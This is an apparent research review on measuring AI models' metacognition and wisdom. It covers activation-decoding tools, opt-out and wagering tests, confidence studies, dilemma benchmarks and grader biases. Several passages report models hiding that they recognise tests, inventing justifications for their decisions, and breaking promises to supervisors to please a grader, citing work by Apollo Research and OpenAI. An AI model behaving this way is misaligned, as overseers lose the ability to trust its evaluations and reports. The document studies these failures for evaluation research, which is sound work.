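Researchers can also try to read a model's activations directly instead of relying on its self-reports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activations.

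Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. A self-report could have revealed this only if the model had volunteered it.

However, the training directly rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The copy that writes the text could add a plausible detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction, or the two copies could come to use a phrase in a way that misleads human readers. The descriptions became more informative on average during training, but any particular sentence could still be wrong.

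Lindsey reports that Anthropic now builds monitors on tools of this kind but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a tool suggests that a model suspects it is being tested, and the model denies it, researchers can't simply trust the tool. They would have to change the parts of the prompt that make it look like a test and see whether the model behaves differently.

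## Tests that infer metacognition from what an AI model does

Monkeys can't fill in a questionnaire or state their confidence as a percentage, so researchers who study animal metacognition offer them a choice that should depend on how sure they are, and watch what they do. The same approach works for AI models. A model can answer a question or pass, bet on its answer, hand the question to a teammate or pay for help. If it monitors its own knowledge, it should pass or seek help mostly on questions it would get wrong.

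### Tests developed for animals

In an opt-out task, an animal can decline a test and take a smaller but certain reward. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes how Hampton showed rhesus macaques a picture and had them match it after a delay. On some trials they could skip the test for a less preferred food. They remembered less after long delays, and they also declined tests after long delays, but the declining could just be a habit after a long wait. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports a more informative comparison: macaques were right more often on memory tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't decline. If they had declined at random, they would have done equally well on both.

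In a wagering task, the subject answers first and then bets on whether the answer was right. Kornell, Son and Terrace showed monkeys six pictures, then nine, only one of which had been among the six. After touching one of the nine, the monkey chose between two icons. One gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after errors.

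The tubes task tests whether animals look for information they lack. An experimenter puts food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while the animal watches and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often when they haven't seen where the food went.

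Each of these results has simpler explanations. An animal might avoid certain pictures because they have earned it fewer rewards, without monitoring anything. To rule this out, researchers hold back the rewards until the end of a block of trials, or switch to a new task to see whether the behaviour carries over. An animal with no answer in mind might also opt out just because no other option attracts it. Researchers can prevent this by offering the choice before the test appears or after the animal has answered. In the tubes task, an ape might simply search until it sees food. But when researchers made looking harder, apes looked much less often if they already knew where the food was, and about as often as before if they didn't.

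Subias and colleagues describe a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking. They add that no single task rules out every simpler explanation, and that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal knows it is uncertain or is only uncertain. The same limit applies to AI models, though a developer who only wants a model to stop when it is likely to be wrong can accept it.

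Language models have a practical advantage over monkeys in these tests because they can read the rules. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the opt-out response strategically. During those trials, they could learn about the pictures instead of learning to judge their own uncertainty.

### When it pays to answer

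Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and passing earns 0. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*k*) = *p*(1 + *k*) − *k*

This is above zero, the score for passing, only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty for an error is 2 points, the threshold for answering is 2/3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 75% chance would gain 0.25.

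A hypothetical model faces 100 questions. It has a 55% chance of being right on each of the first 30, 75% on each of the next 30 and 95% on each of the last 40, and it estimates these chances accurately.

| Cost of an error (*k*) | Answer only above | Questions to pass | Expected points, following the rule | Expected points, answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 77 | 77 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 54 | 54 |
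| 2 | 67% | 30 | 41.5 | 31 |
| 4 | 80% | 60 | 30 | −15 |
| 10 | 91% | 60 | 18 | −153 |
| 100 | 99% | 100 | 0 | −2,223 |

If the model's passing rate stayed the same from the top of the table to the bottom, the model could not be using its confidence to deal with the risk. Researchers need to vary *k* widely to test this, because the rate should not change between *k* = 4 and *k* = 10. None of this model's chances lie between the thresholds for those two values.

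A model might also pass on any question where its confidence is below 70%, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer. It would pass equally often at every penalty, even though it was using its confidence to decide. So researchers also have to check whether the questions it passes on are the ones it would get wrong.

Ordinary benchmarks report accuracy, which amounts to setting *k* to 0. Guessing therefore never scores lower than passing on a question, and a developer who trains a model to do well on these benchmarks has no reason to teach it to pass on questions.

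### Changing the cost of an error

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models under this scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100 points. The questions ranged from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for experts. The models also stated their confidence. They answered almost every question, however high the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

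These are results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fitted its stated confidence | Score | Score if the rule had made the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
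| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The scores are points per question divided by 1 + *k*, so a model that always passed would score 0. GPT-5-mini answered even though its stated confidence averaged 67% and it needed at least 91% to justify answering. Applying the rule to the models' own stated confidence improved all ten scores, which suggests the models weren't using that confidence to decide when to answer. But all ten scores were still below 0, worse than passing on every question, because the stated confidence was too high.

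*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found that six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do the arithmetic needed to weigh a risk but mostly failed to use it while also working on a problem. Under the most extreme rule, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models never had a reason to answer. On graduate-level science questions, they still refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

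When the penalty for an error was 8 points, splitting the work into three successive prompts (answer, estimate confidence, decide) raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 per question. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave an average of −3.43.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model estimated its chance of success. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, but they chose poorly because the estimates were too high.

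The two results conflict less than they seem to. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed at the equivalent of *k* = 1, and Wang and colleagues also found that choices mostly fitted stated confidence when penalties were low. Barkan and colleagues also fitted a separate attitude to risk for each model, which makes it easier for a model's decisions to count as rational.

Barkan and colleagues' study also shows why a better score needn't mean better self-knowledge. They chose contracts that a model had an even chance of being able to complete. After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which let it benefit from its limited ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, though that ability had not improved.

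### Delegating and second chances

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman designed two games in which a model has no reason to state its confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions and learns which ones a teammate got right. For each new question, it then either answers or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate, so he knew which ones it could answer.

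A model that monitors its knowledge should choose to answer the questions it can get right. Many models did this slightly more often than chance, and newer models generally did better. Ackerman then controlled for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest remaining correlation between a model answering a question correctly on its own and choosing to answer it was about 0.3.

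A correct answer is a noisy sign that a model was sure, since an unsure model can guess correctly. Ackerman therefore also used token probabilities, where available, to measure how undecided a model was between the options. This measure predicted delegation better than correctness did, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Even so, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Usually the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone.

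Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others gave reasons that can't have been the real ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had received no feedback on its earlier answers, but it cited its record as 22% in a reply where it delegated and as 64% in another where it answered. It seems to have invented a record to suit each decision.

In the Second Chance Game, a model reads that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to answer again without seeing that answer. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman used as a baseline a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". After allowing for this baseline, the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

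A model could also change its answers by guessing at random, picking something implausible or becoming more erratic, so Ackerman checked for each. Models did better than random guessing on questions they had first got wrong, and most tended to switch to their original second choice, but several became more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Even their success needn't involve monitoring, because a model could compute its usual answer, as Binder's models may have done when predicting their own behaviour, and then avoid it.

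### Asking for help

When a model can consult an expert, the rule changes slightly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, whoever provides it, and a wrong one earns 0. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the model loses 0.1 points for asking, asking earns 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 points on average. The model should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 70%.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 questions, with 54 combinations of expert accuracy and penalty for waiting for the expert. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored at most −0.5 even if the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored 0. Asking was therefore always a mistake, however unsure the model was, but the models still asked on 20.8% to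 94.1% of the questions.

Other changes also had odd effects. Raising the penalty for waiting from 0 to 0.1 points should have made models ask the expert less often, but four models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often. Telling models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, increased asking by up to 23 percentage points. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual change was between −4 and +6.

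In a related test, an outside program that applied the rule for the models, without changing any answers, gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. You et al. then replaced each model's confidence in each question with its overall accuracy, and the program did just as well. The gain therefore came from properly weighing the points that could be lost, and the models' knowledge of which questions they could answer added nothing.

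*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) included a task in which 20 models could answer a question directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time and averaged more than 0.9 points per question. A hint is worth at most half a point, so a model should take one only if its chance of being right without it is below 50%. Answering directly was therefore probably the right choice nearly every time, although Cacioli treats it as a failure to regulate behaviour.

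The questions in both studies were complete, but a model might lack the knowledge to answer them. A test closer to the tubes task would remove a necessary fact from half the questions and record whether the model asked for the fact only when it was missing.

### Stated confidence and action

None of this shows whether confidence causes a model to pass. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this in stages. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to pass, and the researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, which the model could choose when no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Low confidence predicted these choices about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or features of its text did.

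Passing improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. It got 63.7% of all the questions right when it had to answer and 69.1% of those it chose to answer. Passing at random would have left its expected accuracy at 63.7%, so choosing which questions to pass on raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, even though it passed on more than half of them.

The researchers then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with high confidence. Depending on the direction, the model passed on as many as 66.5% of questions or as few as 7.0%. The pattern may not represent confidence alone, because the researchers derived it by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to passing with questions on which the preference was weak. A pattern that only made the model less inclined to pass would have had the same effect.

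The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given percentage. It passed more often as that percentage rose, unlike the models that Wang and colleagues tested. But it was too cautious. When the required level was just 46%, it was as likely to pass as to answer even at 80% confidence. Applying a given threshold may be easier for models than working one out from a penalty, though the two studies used different models and questions.

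*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) directly compares models' stated confidence with their later choices. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence before they knew they could pass. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The models were generally more likely to withdraw answers in which they had stated lower confidence.

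But stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average. Some difference is unsurprising even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of being right. If a model passes when its confidence is below a cut-off, its confidence directly determines the choice, while luck also affects whether an answer is correct.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether a model would pass on a question (a median AUC of 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). So stated confidence and the decision to pass seem to reflect something in common besides knowledge of whether an answer is right, perhaps a readiness to stand by it. If so, agreement between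 them doesn't show that either is accurate, just as two wisdom questionnaires can agree because both reflect a person's self-image.

Models also tended to ask for help more often when they were less confident. In the study by You and colleagues, when there was no penalty for waiting, models asked for help on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. The researchers obtained the confidence ratings with a separate prompt and calibrated them. None of these experiments tested whether models check their work more often when they say they are unsure.

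### How the tests can mislead

A model can skip the right questions because they look hard, as a student might skip the one with the longest formula. In the Delegate Game, visible signs of difficulty often predicted models' choices at least as well as their actual ability did. Nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them.

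Researchers can control for such cues statistically, as Ackerman did, or compare questions of equal difficulty. They can also test whether a program that sees only the question can pick out a model's errors as well as the model's own choices to pass do. If it can, those choices are no evidence of self-knowledge. A stricter version also shows the program the model's answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right. The Qwen model predicted the Llama model's results about as well as the Llama model did, and vice versa.

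A fixed habit of withdrawing answers can also look like good judgment. In Cacioli's other five tasks, models answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even though nearly all of them were right. A test that counted only withdrawn errors would have ranked it near the top. Four Gemini models, by contrast, kept nearly all their answers.

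Cacioli's control subtracts the withdrawal rate for right answers from the rate for wrong ones. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) models how animals might have evolved metacognition, and similarly treats it as a separate trait from a bias towards opting out. Varying the stakes also helps, because a fixed habit won't change with them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference in withdrawal rates, 39 percentage points, and reached 93 points on one task. But it answered 97.7% of that task's 88 questions correctly, so it made only two errors. Withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones would give a difference of 93 points. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, the difference would have been 43 points, so a test of this kind needs questions hard enough to produce many errors.

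Training on the task causes a different problem, because a model's score can improve without the model learning to respond to the task's costs. You et al. trained three models on their help-seeking task and reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, even on new questions. However, the models became less consistent between conditions in which asking for help was worth the same. One version of Qwen3-4B was trained with a fixed waiting cost, so it couldn't have learned to respond to changes in that cost, yet its losses still fell by 51%. Animal researchers deal with this problem by changing the rules to see whether the improvement survives, and the same method applies here. In a new setting, that version of Qwen lost more points than it had before training.

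Models may also recognise that they are taking a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did without saying so. A model that recognises a well-known benchmark might answer every question because guessing usually raises the score, while one that suspects a safety test might be unusually cautious. Researchers could hide the choice to answer or pass in ordinary work, such as filling in a spreadsheet from memory. They could then compare how often the model left cells blank with how often it passed on the same questions in an announced test. New, unpublished questions would also help.

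Finally, scores can depend on the wording and the task. The instructions that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most passes when the required confidence was 100%. That was a sensible way to study how passing works, but the results are weak evidence of how often Gemma would pass under instructions a user happened to write. To estimate that, researchers should report the range of results across wordings.

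They should do the same across tasks. Sonnet's difference was 93 points on one of Cacioli's tasks and 8 points on another, and few models showed evidence of monitoring on all four of Ackerman's question sets. In Cacioli's data, how well models withdrew their errors had almost no relation to how often they answered directly in the hint task (*r* = 0.17). With only 20 models, though, the true correlation could be from −0.29 to 0.57, and the hint task gave good models little reason to ask for a hint.

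## Scoring AI models on dilemmas and combining several methods

For problems without an answer key, such as the quarrel in Willa's family, Johnson and colleagues propose adapting the tests psychologists use to score wise reasoning in people.

They start from two existing ways of building a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Researchers can borrow tasks from psychology experiments, but models have probably read about those tasks in training, and the tasks usually give little context and score only the outcome. Or experts can judge the quality of a model's answers, which works better for assessing reasoning, but someone has to turn the judgments into numbers.

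The proposal combines the two. Researchers would write new, detailed versions of the human dilemmas and ask models to reflect on what to do next. Human raters, or other models if their scores converge, would score both the reasoning and the outcome against criteria set in advance. Some dilemmas would involve choices an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Johnson and colleagues regard this as only a start. They see no substitute for observing a model in real use, and want that step taken slowly because testing beforehand can't reveal everything.

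### Whether models still have these weaknesses

Newer results largely support Johnson and colleagues' view that models often fail to admit ignorance or judge evidence well, but suggest that noticing a problem isn't always the hard part.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as web search. It used questions on which a model was confident but wrong, so its searches were likely to turn up evidence against its belief. A GPT-5 grader then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent noticed a conflict along the way and whether its final answer expressed any remaining doubt.

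Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, detected conflicts well, with an F1 score of 90% on one set of web-research questions. On another set, it expressed doubt in only 13.9% of its wrong answers, and an agent running GPT-5 did so in 1.6%. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks more like a failure of control than of monitoring.

Models can also give other people's opinions too much weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared how much models changed their confidence after advice with how much an ideal reasoner would. When models couldn't see their own first answer, they gave opposing advice about 2.6 times the weight it deserved, but gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight. In a conversation about a dilemma, a model that yields to disagreement this easily could wrongly seem open-minded.

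### Scores on dilemmas so far

Models have done well on tests of social judgment for years. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 on a scale from −24 to 24, while 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five tests for which the human average was 56%. ChatGPT-4 could also write new items for these tests, so it could apply their designers' criteria. However, the tests in both studies offer a list of responses to choose from, and Glück's failed attempt at a multiple-choice wisdom test suggests that picking a wise answer is much easier than producing one.

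*MoReBench* (2025) comes closest to what Johnson and colleagues have in mind. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with at least 20 scoring criteria each, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. In about 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises a person. In the rest, the model decides what to do itself, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. An answer scores 100 if it meets every desirable criterion and none of the harmful ones, and more important criteria carry more weight.

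The researchers checked the criteria by having experts write poor, middling and good answers to 30 of the dilemmas. The scores separated the three levels. Good answers that argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55), as they should on a test of reasoning. A model's size and its math and coding results did not predict its score, which is some evidence that the test measures more than general ability.

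*MoReBench* mainly scored the reasoning that models write before they answer. For models such as GPT-5, only a summary of this text is public, and the researchers liken that summary to a self-report. Even the full text can omit what determined the answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

### Knowing the criteria

New dilemmas stop a model from repeating an answer it has read, but the model may still have read published scoring criteria such as Grossmann's. Glück and Weststrate also print the Berlin criteria beside a sample problem.

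Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, measured how well models know such criteria. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing a list of scoring criteria for each *MoReBench* dilemma, then checked how much of the philosophers' list each model's list covered. These are some of the results for 100 dilemmas:

| Model | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's list | Score of the model's own answers |
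|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than *MoReBench* suggested. They grant that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a sound answer. For a test of wisdom, the lower half of the table is the more worrying part. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, could list the criteria almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6. If training or a prompt leads models to work through such a list in their answers, a weak model could score much like a strong one. (A long list also has many chances to match the philosophers' points, which may flatter all six models.)

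The philosophers' criteria have faults too. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the lists broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average, though the models' answers hadn't changed. For every consideration that appeared only in the philosophers' lists, 2.26 appeared only in the models' lists. However, GPT-5.4 helped decide what counted as missing, and its own lists had the highest ratio of the 11 models, at 4.44.

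A model can easily produce humble prose. Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. With it, the GPT-5 agent admitted doubt in 60.7% of its wrong answers, up from 1.6%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. By contrast, asking people for a wise response lowered some of their Berlin scores.

Sun and colleagues' measure can't show whether the added doubt was useful, because it counts doubt only in wrong answers. An agent that ended every answer with "but I may be mistaken" would score 100%. Subtracting the rate of doubt among right answers, as Cacioli did for withdrawn answers, would fix this.

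### What AI graders reward

Even a fair grader may favour long answers, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a length-adjusted score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of the model's answers in characters. This can reverse a ranking: a model that scores 70 with answers of 2,000 characters drops to 35, while one that scores 40 with answers of 1,000 characters stays at 40. The adjustment is fair only if points rise in proportion to length. *PRBench* (2025), which scores professional reasoning in fields such as law and has a separate category for handling uncertainty, instead reports length alongside the scores.

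Studies disagree on whether AI graders also favour longer answers simply for being longer. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 graders showed almost no preference for longer answers on a standard set of chat questions, though the researchers warn against assuming the same elsewhere. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a length bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as graders, while the older bias towards answers in a particular position had almost disappeared. Emotional tone and signs of authority also influenced their judgements. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some graders that also read images strongly preferred the wordier of two equivalent answers, and that graders tended to favour their own answers.

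*Judging the Judges* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. Three of its five graders preferred answers padded with filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. All five correctly preferred a longer answer when the short one had been cut off. So researchers can't rely on published figures for graders in general. They need to test the grader they plan to use by adding filler and cautious phrases to some wisdom answers and checking whether the scores rise.

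Using several graders helps less than one might hope, since they can share mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a study of Jev, a specialised grading model. On Jev's most confident errors, about 96% of language models' verdicts were wrong in the same way. Johnson and colleagues would accept AI graders if their scores converge, but convergence would mean little unless it included human raters.

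### Learning to please a grader

Training can also teach a model to look for what a grader rewards. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They had to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does what its grader rewards. The two usually behave alike, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend.

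In one experiment, two copies of the same model were trained on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. Both copies then did coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The models came from different stages of training OpenAI's o3. In a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe any released model, but they show that a model's behavior can depend more on what it believes the grader rewards as training continues.

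Telling the models about the grader in a prompt would have been simpler but less informative. In one transcript that the researchers picked as an example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

A model of this kind would do well on any evaluation whose standards it could guess, and the standards for wisdom are easy to guess. Researchers could check for this by adapting the method to teach one copy of a model that graders reward doubt and attention to every side, and another that graders reward short, firm advice. If the copies then wrote very different answers to the same dilemmas, their scores would reflect their beliefs about graders more than how they reason. Differences in what the copies recommended, and in what they did as agents, would matter more than a change of tone alone, since people also write differently for different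 examiners.

### Advice that has to change with the facts

One way to make humble prose worth less is to score what a model recommends as the situation changes. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes scenarios with six stages. Length, cautious words and lists of stakeholders earn nothing unless they affect the decision. In this example, a research sponsor wants to publish data:

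| Stage | What changes | Adequate advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file contains individual people's records | Withhold it and propose checked totals |
| 2 | The totals pass the checks | Release the totals only |
| 3 | The sponsor demands the original file | Keep to the totals |
| 4 | An audit finds that the totals could expose individuals | Pause and investigate |
| 5 | Someone repeats the request more confidently | Keep the pause |
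| 6 | A review approves corrected totals | Release them |

A model that always advised withholding the data would sound prudent but be right at only three stages (1, 4 and 5). A model that gave in to pressure would fail at stages 3 and 5. Piran gives credit for holding firm only if the earlier advice was adequate.

The method still depends on someone deciding which advice is adequate. Piran would have panels of specialists, affected people and ethics reviewers decide this before any model is tested, and would score the models separately under each set of reasonable assumptions. This is expensive because the planned study involves up to 1.24 million individual ratings. So far Piran has only run simulations and a small pilot with an earlier set of criteria, and nobody yet knows whether a high score predicts good decisions.

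### Sampling episodes from logs

Researchers could also adapt the situated measure. They can often read a record of an AI agent's every search, command and message, so they don't have to rely on the agent's own account. For example, if an agent reports that it double-checked a file, they can look in the record to see whether it opened the file again.

Researchers could begin with episodes in which a model faced conflicting evidence, missing information or people with different interests. They could sample both successes and failures, as Rudnev and colleagues did, and add unresolved cases. Sampling at random from each group would prevent anyone from choosing only the flattering episodes.

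Raters would then record whether the model looked for evidence that could prove it wrong, asked the user for information only the user could know, revised its plan when a result contradicted it, and told the user about any remaining doubts. To assess how the model considered other viewpoints, they could note whether it changed a recommendation to protect someone other than the user. Raters should see only the information the model had or could have obtained at the time, because if they know how the episode ended, they may read carelessness into every failure.

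Sun and colleagues show that such scoring is feasible but imperfect. Three people who labelled samples of the agents' records agreed on 85.3% of judgments about whether a final answer admitted doubt, but on only 76% about whether the agent had noticed a conflict. The researchers also counted an agent as having followed up a conflict if it made a new tool call afterwards and finished properly, even if the call had nothing to do with the conflict, so a rater would need to check what the call was for.

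Logs also make it possible to measure how much a model's behavior varies between situations, which takes many episodes. Few people would describe 200 of their own quarrels, but logs can supply that many episodes for a model. Suppose a model checks doubtful facts in 80% of coding episodes and 30% of conversations about health. Its average of 55% describes neither. With 100 episodes of each kind, the two percentages would be accurate to within about 9 points, which is enough to show the difference clearly.

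In real use, a model may still try to please a grader, because it may expect someone to monitor its work. But if an agent checks a backup to impress a monitor, it has still checked the backup. The remaining worry is what it does when it thinks nobody is watching, and logs record that only when the model wrongly believes it is unobserved.

### Privacy and selection

The records that would make the best test are often the most private. Someone who asks for advice about a divorce hasn't agreed to take part in a study, and neither has the spouse. Removing names may not be enough, because the details of a family quarrel can identify the family. Developers could ask users for permission or study their own staff's use of agents, but people who agree may bring easier or less personal problems. For some questions, a program could count an agent's actions, such as running a test before changing a file,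 without anyone reading the conversation.

Selection also affects the comparison between models. People may give harder work to a stronger model, which would then face more situations that call for doubt. Failures enter the sample only if someone notices them, and an error stated confidently may go unnoticed longer than one stated hesitantly.

Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures also distorts the overall rate. Suppose a model is right in 95% of episodes and checks its work in 80% of those, but in only 40% of the episodes in which it is wrong. A sample with equal numbers of each would suggest that it checks 60% of the time. The true rate is

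0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how often failures occur. They could also compare models fairly by restarting the same episodes with each model in a closed copy of the original setting, though some models might realise that the work isn't real.

### Two qualities and three methods

No single method can show whether its scores reflect a quality or the method itself. The tests that Glück and colleagues compared differed in both content and format, so it was hard to tell which caused the disagreements. Measuring two qualities by each of three methods would separate the two explanations. Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod design. For AI models it might look like this:

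| | Self-report | Scored dilemma | Logged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing one's limits | Rates the statement "I notice when I may be wrong" | Score for identifying what the advice depends on | How much more often it flags doubt when wrong than when right |
| Weighing viewpoints | Rates the statement "I consider everyone affected" | Score for presenting and balancing each side | How often it adjusts a plan to protect someone else affected |

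Each model gets six scores, so there are 15 pairwise correlations across models. The next table shows two invented outcomes. In the first, the quality being measured accounts for 50% of the variance in every score and the method for 10%. In the second, these shares are reversed. In both, the two qualities themselves correlate at 0.40, and the rest of the variance is noise.

| Scores compared | Number of pairs | Mostly quality | Mostly method |
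|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different methods | 6 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Different qualities, same method | 3 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Different qualities, different methods | 6 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

In the first outcome, models that recognize their limits in dilemmas also tend to do so in their logs, and this correlation is stronger than the one between the two dilemma scores. That would support the idea that the methods measure a common quality. In the second, the two dilemma scores correlate with each other but hardly predict the logs. Dilemma scores would then mostly reflect something specific to dilemmas, such as writing the kind of answer a grader likes.

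Real results would probably be messier, so researchers should report all 15 correlations. Self-reports and dilemma scores might agree with each other but not with conduct, because a model can do well on both by knowing what wise answers sound like. Dilemma scores and log scores might agree only because the same AI grader scored both and gave longer messages higher scores. To avoid this, researchers could have people score one and AI graders score the other, or they could count actions in the logs.

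If all 15 correlations were about equally high, the models that did well might just be more capable. Adding a mathematics test would help check this. Piran plans a stricter test, checking whether wisdom scores improve predictions of good decisions after accounting for capability and existing measures of metacognition.

### Too few independent models

The hardest part may be finding enough models. With 12 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.10 and 0.83, and an observed correlation of 0.10 with one between about −0.50 and 0.64. These ranges overlap so much that the study could not distinguish the two outcomes in the table. With 60 unrelated models, the range around 0.50 would shrink to between 0.28 and 0.67.

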